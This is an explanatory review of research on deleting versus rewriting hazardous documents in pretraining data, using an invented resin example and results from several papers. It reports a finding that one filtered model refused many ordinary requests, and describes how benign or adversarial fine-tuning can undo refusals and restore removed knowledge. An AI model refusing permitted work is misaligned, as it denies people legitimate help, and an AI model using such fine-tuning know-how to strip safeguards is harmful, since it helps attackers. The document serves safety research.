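# Deleting versus rewriting hazardous documents before pretraining: how to test which leaves less dangerous knowledge

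## The two treatments and the question between them

A large language model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers take most of that corpus from the web, and a small part of the web is text that nobody wants a model to absorb, such as working detail about dangerous pathogens. They can try to deal with this afterwards by training the finished model to refuse certain questions, or they can change the corpus before training starts. The two main ways of changing the corpus both begin with a classifier or keyword list that flags documents as containing hazardous knowledge. Deleting, which most papers call filtering, removes the flagged documents. Rewriting, or recontextualization, replaces each one with a new version from a language model, usually with added context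 about the risks.

Researchers have tested both treatments but measured different outcomes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, deleted documents and measured their models' knowledge of biology. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rewrote documents and measured how often their models complied with harmful requests. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the two papers don't show which treatment leaves less dangerous knowledge.

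### One note, treated both ways

Take an invented resin called corvaline, and pretend that knowing how to make it is dangerous. Somewhere on the web sits a chemist's laboratory note:

> In Corvaline batch 7, the resin sets at 61 °C and needs 4 g of powdered oyster shell per litre, or it stays liquid. Stirring for more than nine minutes makes it cloudy and useless. Splashes on skin should be rinsed off with cool water.

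The note holds three technical facts (the temperature, the additive and the time limit) and a line of first aid. A classifier flags it.

If the developer deletes the note, the model never trains on any of it, including the first-aid information. The model might still learn the temperature from a forum post that the classifier missed.

If the developer has the note rewritten as a classroom discussion, the result might look like this:

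> Class, today's subject needs care. People have hurt others with corvaline, and nobody should try to make it. We study it because understanding a danger helps us take it seriously. Corvaline is a resin that sets at 61 °C. It stays liquid unless it contains 4 grams of powdered oyster shell per litre, and it clouds if someone stirs it for longer than nine minutes. If it splashes on you, rinse your skin with cool water and tell an adult.

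The tone has changed completely. The three facts are all still there, and somebody who wanted to make corvaline would do as well with the teacher's script as with the chemist's note. But a rewriting model could also have produced this:

> Class, today's subject needs care. Corvaline is a resin that hardens when someone warms it with the right additive. People have hurt others with it, so we won't go into how they made it. If it splashes on you, rinse your skin with cool water and tell an adult.

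This version removes the dangerous specifics and keeps the first-aid advice. Both versions are rewrites and both carry a warning, so one has to check which facts each contains to know what a model could learn from it.

### Knowing, saying and relearning

A treatment of the corpus can change three different things about the finished model. Suppose a user asks at what temperature corvaline sets.

Here, *knowledge* means only that the model's parameters make the right answer more likely than wrong ones, for instance "61" more likely than "48" or "75". *Compliance* is whether the model answers when someone asks. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies, often as judged by a second model. *Recoverability* is how easily an outsider can restore the knowledge, or add it in the first place. The usual tool is fine-tuning, which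 means further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. Adversarial fine-tuning uses hazardous text to try to bring back the unwanted knowledge. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary text, such as school mathematics problems, and can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

A model's willingness to answer a dangerous question doesn't show whether it knows the answer. A model trained on the teacher's script may have learned "61 °C" along with a habit of declining to discuss it, so its attack success rate is low even though its knowledge is intact. A model that never saw the note may readily give a wrong answer, such as "48". Something similar happened when Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical text out of pretraining. Some of their models' answers to health questions were mostly coherent and entirely false. Such answers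 are a nuisance, but they give a would-be attacker very little. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* similarly argues that a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb is unlikely to help someone build one, even if it never refuses.

The distinction may also explain why the two literatures seem to disagree about deletion. Some studies found that models trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests more often, perhaps because a model needs examples of harmful behaviour to learn to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this applies to propensities like toxicity, which need no precise information, but not to scientific knowledge, which models learn from a small set of documents.

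Recoverability is less obviously a separate thing, but a model can score badly on questions about corvaline without having lost the knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a topic. Before any attack, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, so by that test it seemed to have the least medical knowledge. They then fine-tuned all the models on medical papers, and the RMU model's errors fell almost at once. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most resistant filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read) as the RMU model to catch up with an ordinary model. A model trained on data with whole documents deleted needed only about 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

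Models that missed the hazardous text also differ in how hard they are to teach. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained on a filtered corpus and added gradient ascent, which pushes a model away from predicting chosen text. To match an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone.

How much this matters depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A company that keeps them on its own servers can monitor what users type, block accounts and withdraw a model that causes problems. Recoverability still matters somewhat in that case, because some companies let customers fine-tune models through an interface. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with that access. Once the weights are public, anyone can download and retrain a copy, and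 the developer can't recall it. O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid safeguards that developers had added after pretraining.

For an open-weight model, a low attack success rate on release day is weak evidence of how the model will behave after a determined attacker has had a week to modify it. The public's protection then depends on what knowledge the model lacks and how hard it is to supply. EleutherAI claims only *resistance* to tampering, because enough good hazardous text would presumably teach any model, and the hope is that an attacker doesn't have enough.

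### Why researchers measure stand-ins

Researchers in this field almost always test for proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful knowledge that tends to accompany the truly dangerous material, rather than for the dangerous material itself. The standard benchmark is WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions in it. Each has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%.

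Researchers test proxies for dangerous knowledge partly so that they can publish their questions, data and results without giving out dangerous instructions. Proxies also let them work with smaller models. Rathi and Radford say they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping neighbouring biology, assuming that what works for one body of knowledge should work for another. That assumption seems reasonable, but it might not hold. A high WMDP-Bio score shows that a model has absorbed relevant facts, but not that it could guide someone through a project, which may take other abilities such as using tools and reading images, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

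### Two expectations

There are two respectable guesses about what rewriting does to hazardous knowledge.

According to the first, rewriting preserves the hazard because its designers built it to preserve information. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) say they want the model to "know about" the topic, and they ask for rewrites that keep useful factual or domain knowledge. They borrow their method from Maini and colleagues, whose early instructions produced text that skipped key points, and who revised the wording until the rewriting model kept more. One finished prompt calls for a podcast script that retains "all core ideas" and explains why the sensitive ones are sensitive. A rewrite of the corvaline note made with that prompt would probably keep the 61 °C.

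Research on removing abusive language supports the same conclusion. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, used a model to remove the abuse from 100,000 pairs of messages from a toxic 4chan board. They then fine-tuned a second model on the cleaned text and tested it on facts drawn from the originals. It answered 92% of the questions correctly. Rewriting to remove the tone kept most of the facts, which is good when the facts are harmless.

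The second expectation is that rewriting can drop the dangerous specifics and save what deletion would throw away. Jiang and colleagues have evidence for this one too. They generated descriptions of 10,000 fictional companies, declared the identity of each incoming chief executive private and the rest public, and trained small models on different versions of the data:

| Training data | Public facts recalled | Private facts recalled |
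|---|---|---|
| Original text | 32% | 26% |
| Text redacted by an automatic detector | 0% | 0% |
| Text rewritten by a language model | 25% | 0% |

The detector blanked out every personal name it found, which removed public facts along with private ones. The rewriting model could distinguish between them. The experiment used fine-tuning on short question-and-answer data, and redaction isn't quite deletion, but the result shows that rewriting can remove information selectively.

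Deletion does remove useful information. Rathi and Radford note that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes a good deal of harmless text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of the filters that developers run on training data and model outputs, one annotator wanted to keep a medical sentence because removing it would mean a "loss of health related infos for people with the condition." Li and colleagues measured the loss in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. When they deleted everything that mentioned a harmful effect, attacks almost stopped working, but accuracy on safe questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

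The two guesses conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues removed the private facts because they could specify exactly which facts were private. An instruction to remove "the name of the incoming chief executive" is easy to follow. An instruction to remove "whatever would help somebody make a weapon" is much harder, and sometimes the dangerous detail is also the useful one. The podcast prompt from Maini and colleagues has this problem. It tells the model to keep all core ideas and to "remove or rephrase" harmful content, but in the corvaline note the core ideas *are* the harmful content. We can't tell from the prompt which instruction the model would follow. The first guess seems somewhat likelier for prompts of this kind, though a script for middle-school students may well omit exact quantities simply because they are dull to listen to.

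### The question

With the same flagged documents and the same training budget, does rewriting lower hazardous knowledge as much as deleting does?

Both treatments have to act on the same documents, because otherwise a difference between the models might only reflect a better classifier. Those documents have to include flagged text from annealing, a short final stage of pretraining on higher-quality and more specialised text, since a developer who cleaned only the main corpus could let the same facts back in. The training budgets have to match, or the model with deleted documents might know less simply because it had read less. The test also has to measure the models' knowledge rather than their compliance.

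Li and colleagues compared the two treatments directly in an artificial world. They counted statements as harmful if they went from a bad effect to the drug that causes it. They deleted those statements for one model and reworded them as warnings for another. After benign fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 43% of the time against the first model and 62% against the second. Deletion left the model less vulnerable to attack, but both models had also read the same facts in the forward direction, that a given drug leads to a given bad effect, and could in principle work backwards from those. Neither treatment had removed the underlying knowledge from the corpus, and an attack success rate can't separate what a model had learned from how readily it would say it.

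A direct answer compares three scores on the same knowledge test. Write *K* for the score of a model whose flagged documents the developer left alone, rewrote or deleted. Then

$$\text{share of the filtering effect} = \frac{K_{\text{untreated}} - K_{\text{rewritten}}}{K_{\text{untreated}} - K_{\text{deleted}}}$$

Suppose the untreated model answers 50% of the questions correctly and the model trained with the hazardous documents deleted answers 30%. If the model trained with them rewritten scores 45%, rewriting has lowered the score by 5 points, a quarter of the 20-point drop from deletion. If it scores 30%, rewriting has matched deletion. Repeating the test after adversarial fine-tuning shows whether the two models still score the same.

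The share can also be negative. If the model trained on rewrites scored 52%, it would have learned more than the model trained on the untouched documents. This is plausible, since a fact may well be easier to learn from a clear classroom explanation than from a chemist's rough notes.

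## What filtering studies show about deleting documents

Deleting documents before training lowers a model's knowledge of their subject. Four teams have shown this by training models from scratch with and without some body of text. The drop ranges from slight to nearly total, depending on the filter and the test. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, and a fair test of rewriting would probably copy much of its design.

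### Two filters and a matched budget

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from an English web corpus of about 410 million documents. The other 50 billion, used for the annealing stage, were half fresh web text, about 30% academic papers and encyclopedia articles, and the rest mostly instructions with answers. They included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio, because they could measure how much knowledge filtering removed only if the unfiltered model had that knowledge. They stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full benchmark.

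To find examples of what to filter out, O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers collected for the WMDP benchmark. The collection has 24,453 papers containing proxy knowledge, including those behind the benchmark's questions. They had a language model list the specialised terms in 15,231 of these papers, then check whether each term was related to biological risk. They dropped unrelated terms and those that appeared too often in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

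The filter has two stages. A simple text search finds documents that contain at least two of the listed terms. A small classifier then scores each of those documents in chunks and flags the document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The search needs very little computation and clears more than 90% of documents, so even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

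The two main filtered models differ in where they use the classifier:

- The *strong filter* skips the classifier and deletes every document with two listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents.
- The *weak filter* does the same in pretraining, but in annealing it deletes only the documents that the classifier also flags, which came to 4.96%.

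Deleting documents leaves fewer tokens to train on. O'Brien and colleagues made up the difference by repeating a little of the remaining corpus, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. For the weak filter's annealing stage, they also added documents that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had approved. Without those documents, the filtered model would have trained on less science of every kind, and a low score might have reflected that instead of the missing hazardous text.

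### How much knowledge went missing

The models took closed-book tests, in which the prompt contained no passage with the answer. The first row below covers only the WMDP-Bio questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. The second comes from a cloze test, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer without showing it the list of options. Guessing would score 25% on either. The other four rows measure general ability.

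| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice without shortcuts | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
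| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

Filtering lowered the model's multiple-choice score by 8.5 or 9.3 points, about half of its 18-point lead over guessing. It eliminated the model's whole lead on the cloze test. The filtered models still scored about nine points above guessing on multiple choice, which could reflect knowledge from documents that the filter missed or skill at ruling out implausible options. The cloze scores support the second explanation, but not decisively, because the cloze test is harder and might not detect a little leftover knowledge.

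General ability barely changed. The strong filter's model lost 1.7 points on MMLU, and some of that loss may come from the test's biology and virology questions. The weak filter's seven-point gain on LAMBADA probably means little, because scores on that test seem erratic. O'Brien and colleagues report 47.08% for the unfiltered model in one table and 51.87% in another. Their WMDP-Bio scores are steadier. The unfiltered model gets between 42.97% and 43.55% on the shortcut-free questions, depending on the table. The nine-point drop after filtering is much larger than that variation, but the difference of less than one point between the two filters is not. They also trained models with two other combinations of the filters. All four filtered models scored between 34% and 37% on multiple choice and between 24% and 27% on cloze, and it's unlikely that four separate training runs would fall that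 far by chance.

Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice science questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the unfiltered model and the weak filter's model further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with the listed terms. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten.

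A team at Anthropic found a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, and they kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the part of each score above chance:

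$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The absolute drop is 2.9 points. The same formula applied to the full WMDP-Bio benchmark gives a 46% reduction for the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues and 42% for the weak one. The results of the two experiments are therefore closer than the raw points suggest, but they still differ, and it's hard to say why. Chen and colleagues started from a model that barely beat guessing and chose a threshold at which none of their tests of useful ability fell significantly, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much.

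The drop from deletion is the denominator in the share of the filtering effect, so its size affects how precisely a test can measel rewriting. In a setup like Anthropic's, the results for rewriting that did nothing and rewriting that matched deletion would differ by about three points. In a setup like that of O'Brien and colleagues, they would differ by nine to twelve points, making it easier to tell a partial effect from a full one.

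### What the filters missed and what they wrongly deleted

O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list flags 98.21% of the hazardous documents in a labelled set (its recall), and that 44.02% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). At face value, deleting every flagged document would leave about 2 of every 100 hazardous documents in the corpus, and about 56 of every 100 deleted documents would be harmless.

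Neither number applies to the real corpus. Most of the labelled set consisted of scientific papers, along with lectures, exams and articles that a language model had made from those papers. The web pages in the set all came from documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so the recall figure doesn't measure how often the list misses an ordinary web page that explains the same science in plainer words.

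The precision on web pages is probably much worse than 44%. A language model classified only around 11% of about 75,000 flagged pages as containing the targeted knowledge. As a rough cross-check, another version of the filter, which used the classifier throughout with a much stricter threshold, removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list alone removed. If both figures are roughly right, about 1% of the corpus was hazardous, or some 4 million documents, while the strong filter deleted about 34 million. A 2% miss rate would still have left some 80,000 hazardous documents in the training data.

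Even the weak filter removed harmless documents, including a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia page on a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a forum thread about protecting software from being copied. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but they didn't try to measure those rates on the training corpus because labelling so much text would be difficult.

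Documents that a filter misses stay in the corpus whether the flagged ones are deleted or rewritten, so whatever a model learns from them raises its score in both cases. A developer who rewrote every document flagged by this keyword list would also spend considerable money, mostly on text that was never dangerous.

A filter that looks accurate on labelled examples can also fail to reduce what a model learns about hazards. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had a model generate some by answering harmless science questions for one set and WMDP questions for the other. Their most accurate classifier on this test was a large model with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to check a smaller classifier's decisions. The models trained on the result did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained with no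 filter. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from their generated ones. Training a model on the filtered data seems to be the only reliable way to find out whether a filter works.

### Deleting words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a topic. In the web corpus that Rathi and Radford used, their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens at all, so deleting the flagged documents still leaves medical text scattered through the rest.

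They tried deleting individual tokens. This required labels, and no large supply of text has every medical word marked. They made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which respond to recognisable subjects. They picked out about 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two. To catch whole phrases, they also marked neighbouring tokens that activated any of these features. They then used the labels to train a small classifier that could mark up the pretraining corpus with little compute.

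They then treated the marked tokens in one of two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each marked token, so the original token never reaches the model. If the target were knowledge of how to make corvaline, ideal token removal would blank out the temperature, the additive and the time limit in the chemist's note, and keep the advice about rinsing skin with cool water. In that respect it resembles a rewrite that drops the dangerous specifics.

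Rathi and Radford mostly measured *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts a text. A high loss on medical articles suggests that a model knows little medicine. When they varied the strictness of both filters on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering raised the loss on biology papers less than document filtering did for the same rise in loss on medical papers.

Their most striking number is a 7000-fold compute slowdown, which needs some explaining. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's medical loss against the computing power spent on it. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line. They then took a filtered model, which used an amount of compute $C_{\text{filtered}}$ and reached some loss $L$, and read off the line how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

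$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, this ratio was over 7000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

Loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so even a modest difference in loss can correspond to a 7000-fold slowdown. The figure doesn't mean that the model has one seven-thousandth of the medical knowledge. If loss shrank in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented figure), a 7000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss only about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown to one about 19% higher. Rathi and Radford say that their models span two orders of magnitude in compute, while a factor of 7000 is nearly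 four. The matching unfiltered model therefore seems to be smaller than any in the main series, and the exact figure depends on the straight line continuing that far down.

That doesn't affect the ranking of the methods, which other tests support. The largest models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering led to a lower score on one of them. Another language model judged the token-filtered models' free-text answers to common health questions to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering reduced correctness less.

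The timing of filtering also mattered. In smaller models, filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

A model may not need to know about a danger in order to refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model with whole documents deleted refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Both filtered models had lost medical knowledge, so a lack of knowledge can't by itself explain why the second one refused so many ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think refusal training works here because the model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. If so, the training might not work as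 well for toxic language, which uses ordinary words.

### When hazardous text slips through

Every filter misses something. Rathi and Radford tested how such mistakes affect filtering by deliberately swapping some of their classifier's labels. Their best classifier already disagreed with 11% of the reference labels. A small increase in errors from there made filtering much less effective, though each further increase mattered less. Rathi and Radford could compensate by setting the filter to remove far more text than necessary. Large enough models then learned most of the useful material from the remaining text, but they still did somewhat worse on everything.

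Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make the mistakes matter less. Their method, selective gradient masking, keeps the hazardous documents in the corpus but confines what the model learns from them to a small set of its parameters. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a few components in every layer of the model for the unwanted subject.
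2. When the model reads a document labelled as hazardous, training updates only the reserved components.
3. When it reads a document labelled as safe, the reserved components are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
4. When it reads a document with no confident label, training proceeds normally.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved components to zero.

The hope is that an unlabelled hazardous document will mostly change the reserved components anyway, because those components already handle its subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and leaving some Spanish stories unlabelled. A filtered model's grasp of Spanish recovered quickly when even a few stories got past the filter, but recovered much more slowly under gradient masking.

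They also measured how much Spanish leaked through. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus known amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve relating the quantity of Spanish text to the resulting loss. In one run, a masked model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. According to the curve, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000, or about 0.7% as many. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, since the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. A similar curve could make a rewriting experiment easier to interpret by converting a score of, say, 40% after training on the rewritten corpus into an estimate of how much of the original text would have taught a model the same amount.

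The second experiment used naturally occurring labelling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's topic labels. An article labelled as medicine may also explain a lot of biology. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter that deleted only biology articles and a strict one that also deleted medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter removed more biology than the weak one but did more damage to those neighbouring subjects. Gradient masking removed more biology than either filter, and it damaged the neighbouring subjects more than the weak filter but less than the strict one. It needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

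It's still unclear whether missed documents become a bigger problem as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their classifier made mistakes. Shilov and colleagues suggest the opposite, citing research in which the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same holds for missed documents, larger models would need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend could reverse once models can learn a capability from a handful of examples. The drop that O'Brien and colleagues found at 6.9 billion parameters suggests that filtering still works at that size, but the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these experiments.

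### The missing arm

Within each experiment, the models had the same architecture and were trained on about the same amount of text, but the researchers treated the targeted material differently. This is good evidence that removing the text reduces the model's knowledge. Strictly speaking, most of these experiments show the effect of replacing the flagged text, since the researchers made up the difference with repeated, extra or approved documents.

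Filtering studies don't show which parts of a flagged document models learn hazardous knowledge from. A virology paper contains specific findings, specialised vocabulary and many hints about which ideas belong together. Deleting the paper removes all of these at once, while a rewrite might keep the vocabulary and remove the findings, or keep both. We can't predict the effect of either rewrite from the fall in scores after deletion. There is some reason to think that vocabulary affects the score, since O'Brien and colleagues found that training filtered models on deliberately false biology text often raised their results.

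To learn what rewriting does, one would need an arm in which the model reads faithful rewrites of the same documents that the filter would have deleted. None of the four papers has one:

| Study | Knowledge targeted | Treatments of the text |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Proxy knowledge for biological weapons | Left alone; deleted by several filters; deleted, with false documents added |
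| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Left alone; deleted by several filters |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Left alone; documents deleted; tokens masked; tokens removed |
| Shilov and colleagues | Spanish; biology | Left alone; deleted; confined to reserved components |

Two of the papers involve generated versions of existing text. In Shilov and colleagues' study, the Spanish stories are machine translations of the English ones, but Spanish was the target for removal, and the translations didn't replace anything a filter had deleted.

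O'Brien and colleagues came closer to making this comparison. Besides the false documents, they had a language model turn thousands of hazardous papers into lectures, exams and articles, with instructions to keep all the technical terms and numerical data in the lectures and articles. These were the kind of faithful rewrites the comparison needs, except that they lacked warnings about the risks. The researchers used the rewrites only to train and test the filter, and did not train any language model on them in place of the originals.

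## What rewriting studies have measured

Maini and colleagues trained models on rewrites that were meant to keep the facts, from a collection of over 100 billion tokens. Their results are decent evidence that rewriting can make a model better behaved, but weak evidence about what the model still knows, because they report no test of hazardous knowledge.

### How *Safety Pretraining* sorts and treats text

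Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and generated textbooks. They scored each web document from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) with both a small classifier and a larger language model, and used the higher score. This rule catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. One model they tried as a scorer gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for risk of self-harm and radiation exposure.

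The treatment depends on the score:

- Documents with a score of 0 stay as they are.
- A language model rewrites documents with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and adds context about the risks.
- Documents with scores of 4 and 5 become dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. A model then turns these dialogues into articles that teach the moral lesson, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

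The worst documents therefore never get a faithful rewrite. If the corvaline note scored 5, the model would train on text in which someone asks how to make corvaline and a teacher declines to explain. That text would probably omit the 61 °C figure, so in terms of facts, the result would be closer to deleting the note than to rewriting it.

The note might also score 0, because Maini and colleagues built the scale around general harms such as harassment, fraud and violence, and a dry technical paper may not look harmful in that sense. Sam and colleagues, who reused the scores and the treated text, say the method probably needs more work to handle biological weapons and cybersecurity.

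### Lower compliance at almost every step

To find out which treatments helped, Maini and colleagues trained models on progressively richer mixtures. They taught each model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Straight after safety training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, too few to compare them, so the attack success rates below are from after the benign fine-tuning on mathematics. The other two columns show scores on general tests. TriviaQA tests knowledge of trivia, and guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

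| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, untreated | 38.8% | 35.2% | 27.4% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 34.6% | 27.1% |
| Score 0, plus rewrites of scores 1 to 3 | 33.6% | 33.0% | 28.7% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given | not given |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

Deleting everything above score 0 made the model more compliant than leaving the corpus unfiltered. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later addition lowered the compliance rate, with rewrites reducing it by 10.2 points, refusal dialogues by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but its reduction was the smallest of the three.

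The second and third rows come close to the comparison we need. Neither model was trained on the original harmful documents, but one was trained on rewrites of the milder ones. The attack success rate was 10 points lower with rewriting than with deletion.

That ranking could easily reverse if we counted correct answers instead. For requests that need facts,

$$P(\text{correct harmful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies})$$

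The ablation estimates only the first factor. Suppose the model trained without the deleted documents is right 5% of the time when it complies, because it never read the facts, and the model trained on rewrites is right 50% of the time. (Both accuracies are invented.) Then the first model gives a correct harmful answer to about 2 requests in 100 (43.8% × 5% ≈ 2.2%), and the second to about 17 (33.6% × 50% = 16.8%). The second model is more useful to an attacker even though it refuses more often. At these compliance rates, rewriting leads to fewer correct harmful answers only if the model trained on rewrites is less than 1.3 times as accurate as the other one. The attack success rate is a reasonable measure for requests that need no special facts, such as writing an insulting message.

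Maini and colleagues argue that rewriting preserves facts and that training on safe text alone risks a significant loss of them. But the model trained only on text scored 0 did about as well as the untreated model on general tests, and slightly better on TriviaQA than the model trained with rewrites. These tests don't cover hazardous subjects, so a model could lose all its hazardous knowledge with little change in its scores. Running WMDP-Bio on the same models probably wouldn't help either, because they barely beat guessing on MMLU and the untreated model may have too little knowledge of advanced biology for any treatment to remove.

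The version of the method with the lowest rate, about 8% after benign fine-tuning, keeps unsafe passages in the corpus and inserts a special marker throughout them. During generation, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. This can steer a model away from harmful text very effectively, but the model has still trained on that text.

### What else differed between the models

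Even as a result about compliance, the drop from 43.8% to 33.6% is hard to attribute to the warnings. The score 0 training data contained very little about violence, fraud or drugs, while the data with rewrites covered all three. Plain paraphrases without warnings might have helped just as much, but no model in the ablation was trained on them.

The amounts of text are another problem, because the rewrites changed more than the treatment of the flagged documents. Each addition displaced some ordinary text if every model trained on the same number of tokens, and if the totals differed, some models had more training than others.

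The rewrites are also synthetic, written by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. If Llama's makers had already trained it to be careful about sensitive subjects, a model trained on billions of tokens of its text may learn the same caution. One could check this by adding an equal amount of text by the same Llama model on harmless subjects to the training data. If compliance fell by a similar amount, the warnings would explain less of the drop.

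The refusal dialogues probably help because they show someone declining requests for malware or help with fraud, which is more or less what the test requires. But we have no reason to expect that practice at declining makes a model forget anything.

It's also unclear how much these rates would vary between training runs of the same model, so a five-point difference might be due to chance.

### When to start

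Sam and colleagues tested when in pretraining to introduce the rewrites, refusals and moral education. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each, using only safe text until they added this material to the mixture. They compared adding it at 0%, 20% and 60% of the way through training, and also trained a model on safe text alone.

With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least before any chat training, and the model with only safe text complied most. After benign fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. But when Sam and colleagues added the markers and the search procedure that avoids them, starting at the beginning worked best, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the markers go with.

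Starting later also means training on less treated text. Starting 60% of the way through training leaves only the last 240 billion tokens for the new mixture. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must also matter because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of treated text. That pattern suggests timing matters, but it could also mean that a moderate amount of treated text works better than a large or small one. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require giving models the same amount of treated text at different times.

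Their tests of general ability include a curious result on trivia:

| Treated text begins | Average of seven general tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The model that read treated text throughout recalled about twice as many trivia answers as the one that read only safe text. Maini and colleagues found no such gain with very similar models, and the prompts may explain the difference. Sam and colleagues asked the trivia questions without showing the model any worked examples. Many of the treated documents are conversations, so the model that read them may have scored higher because it was better at recognising a question and giving a short answer, not because the rewrites kept facts that deletion would have lost.

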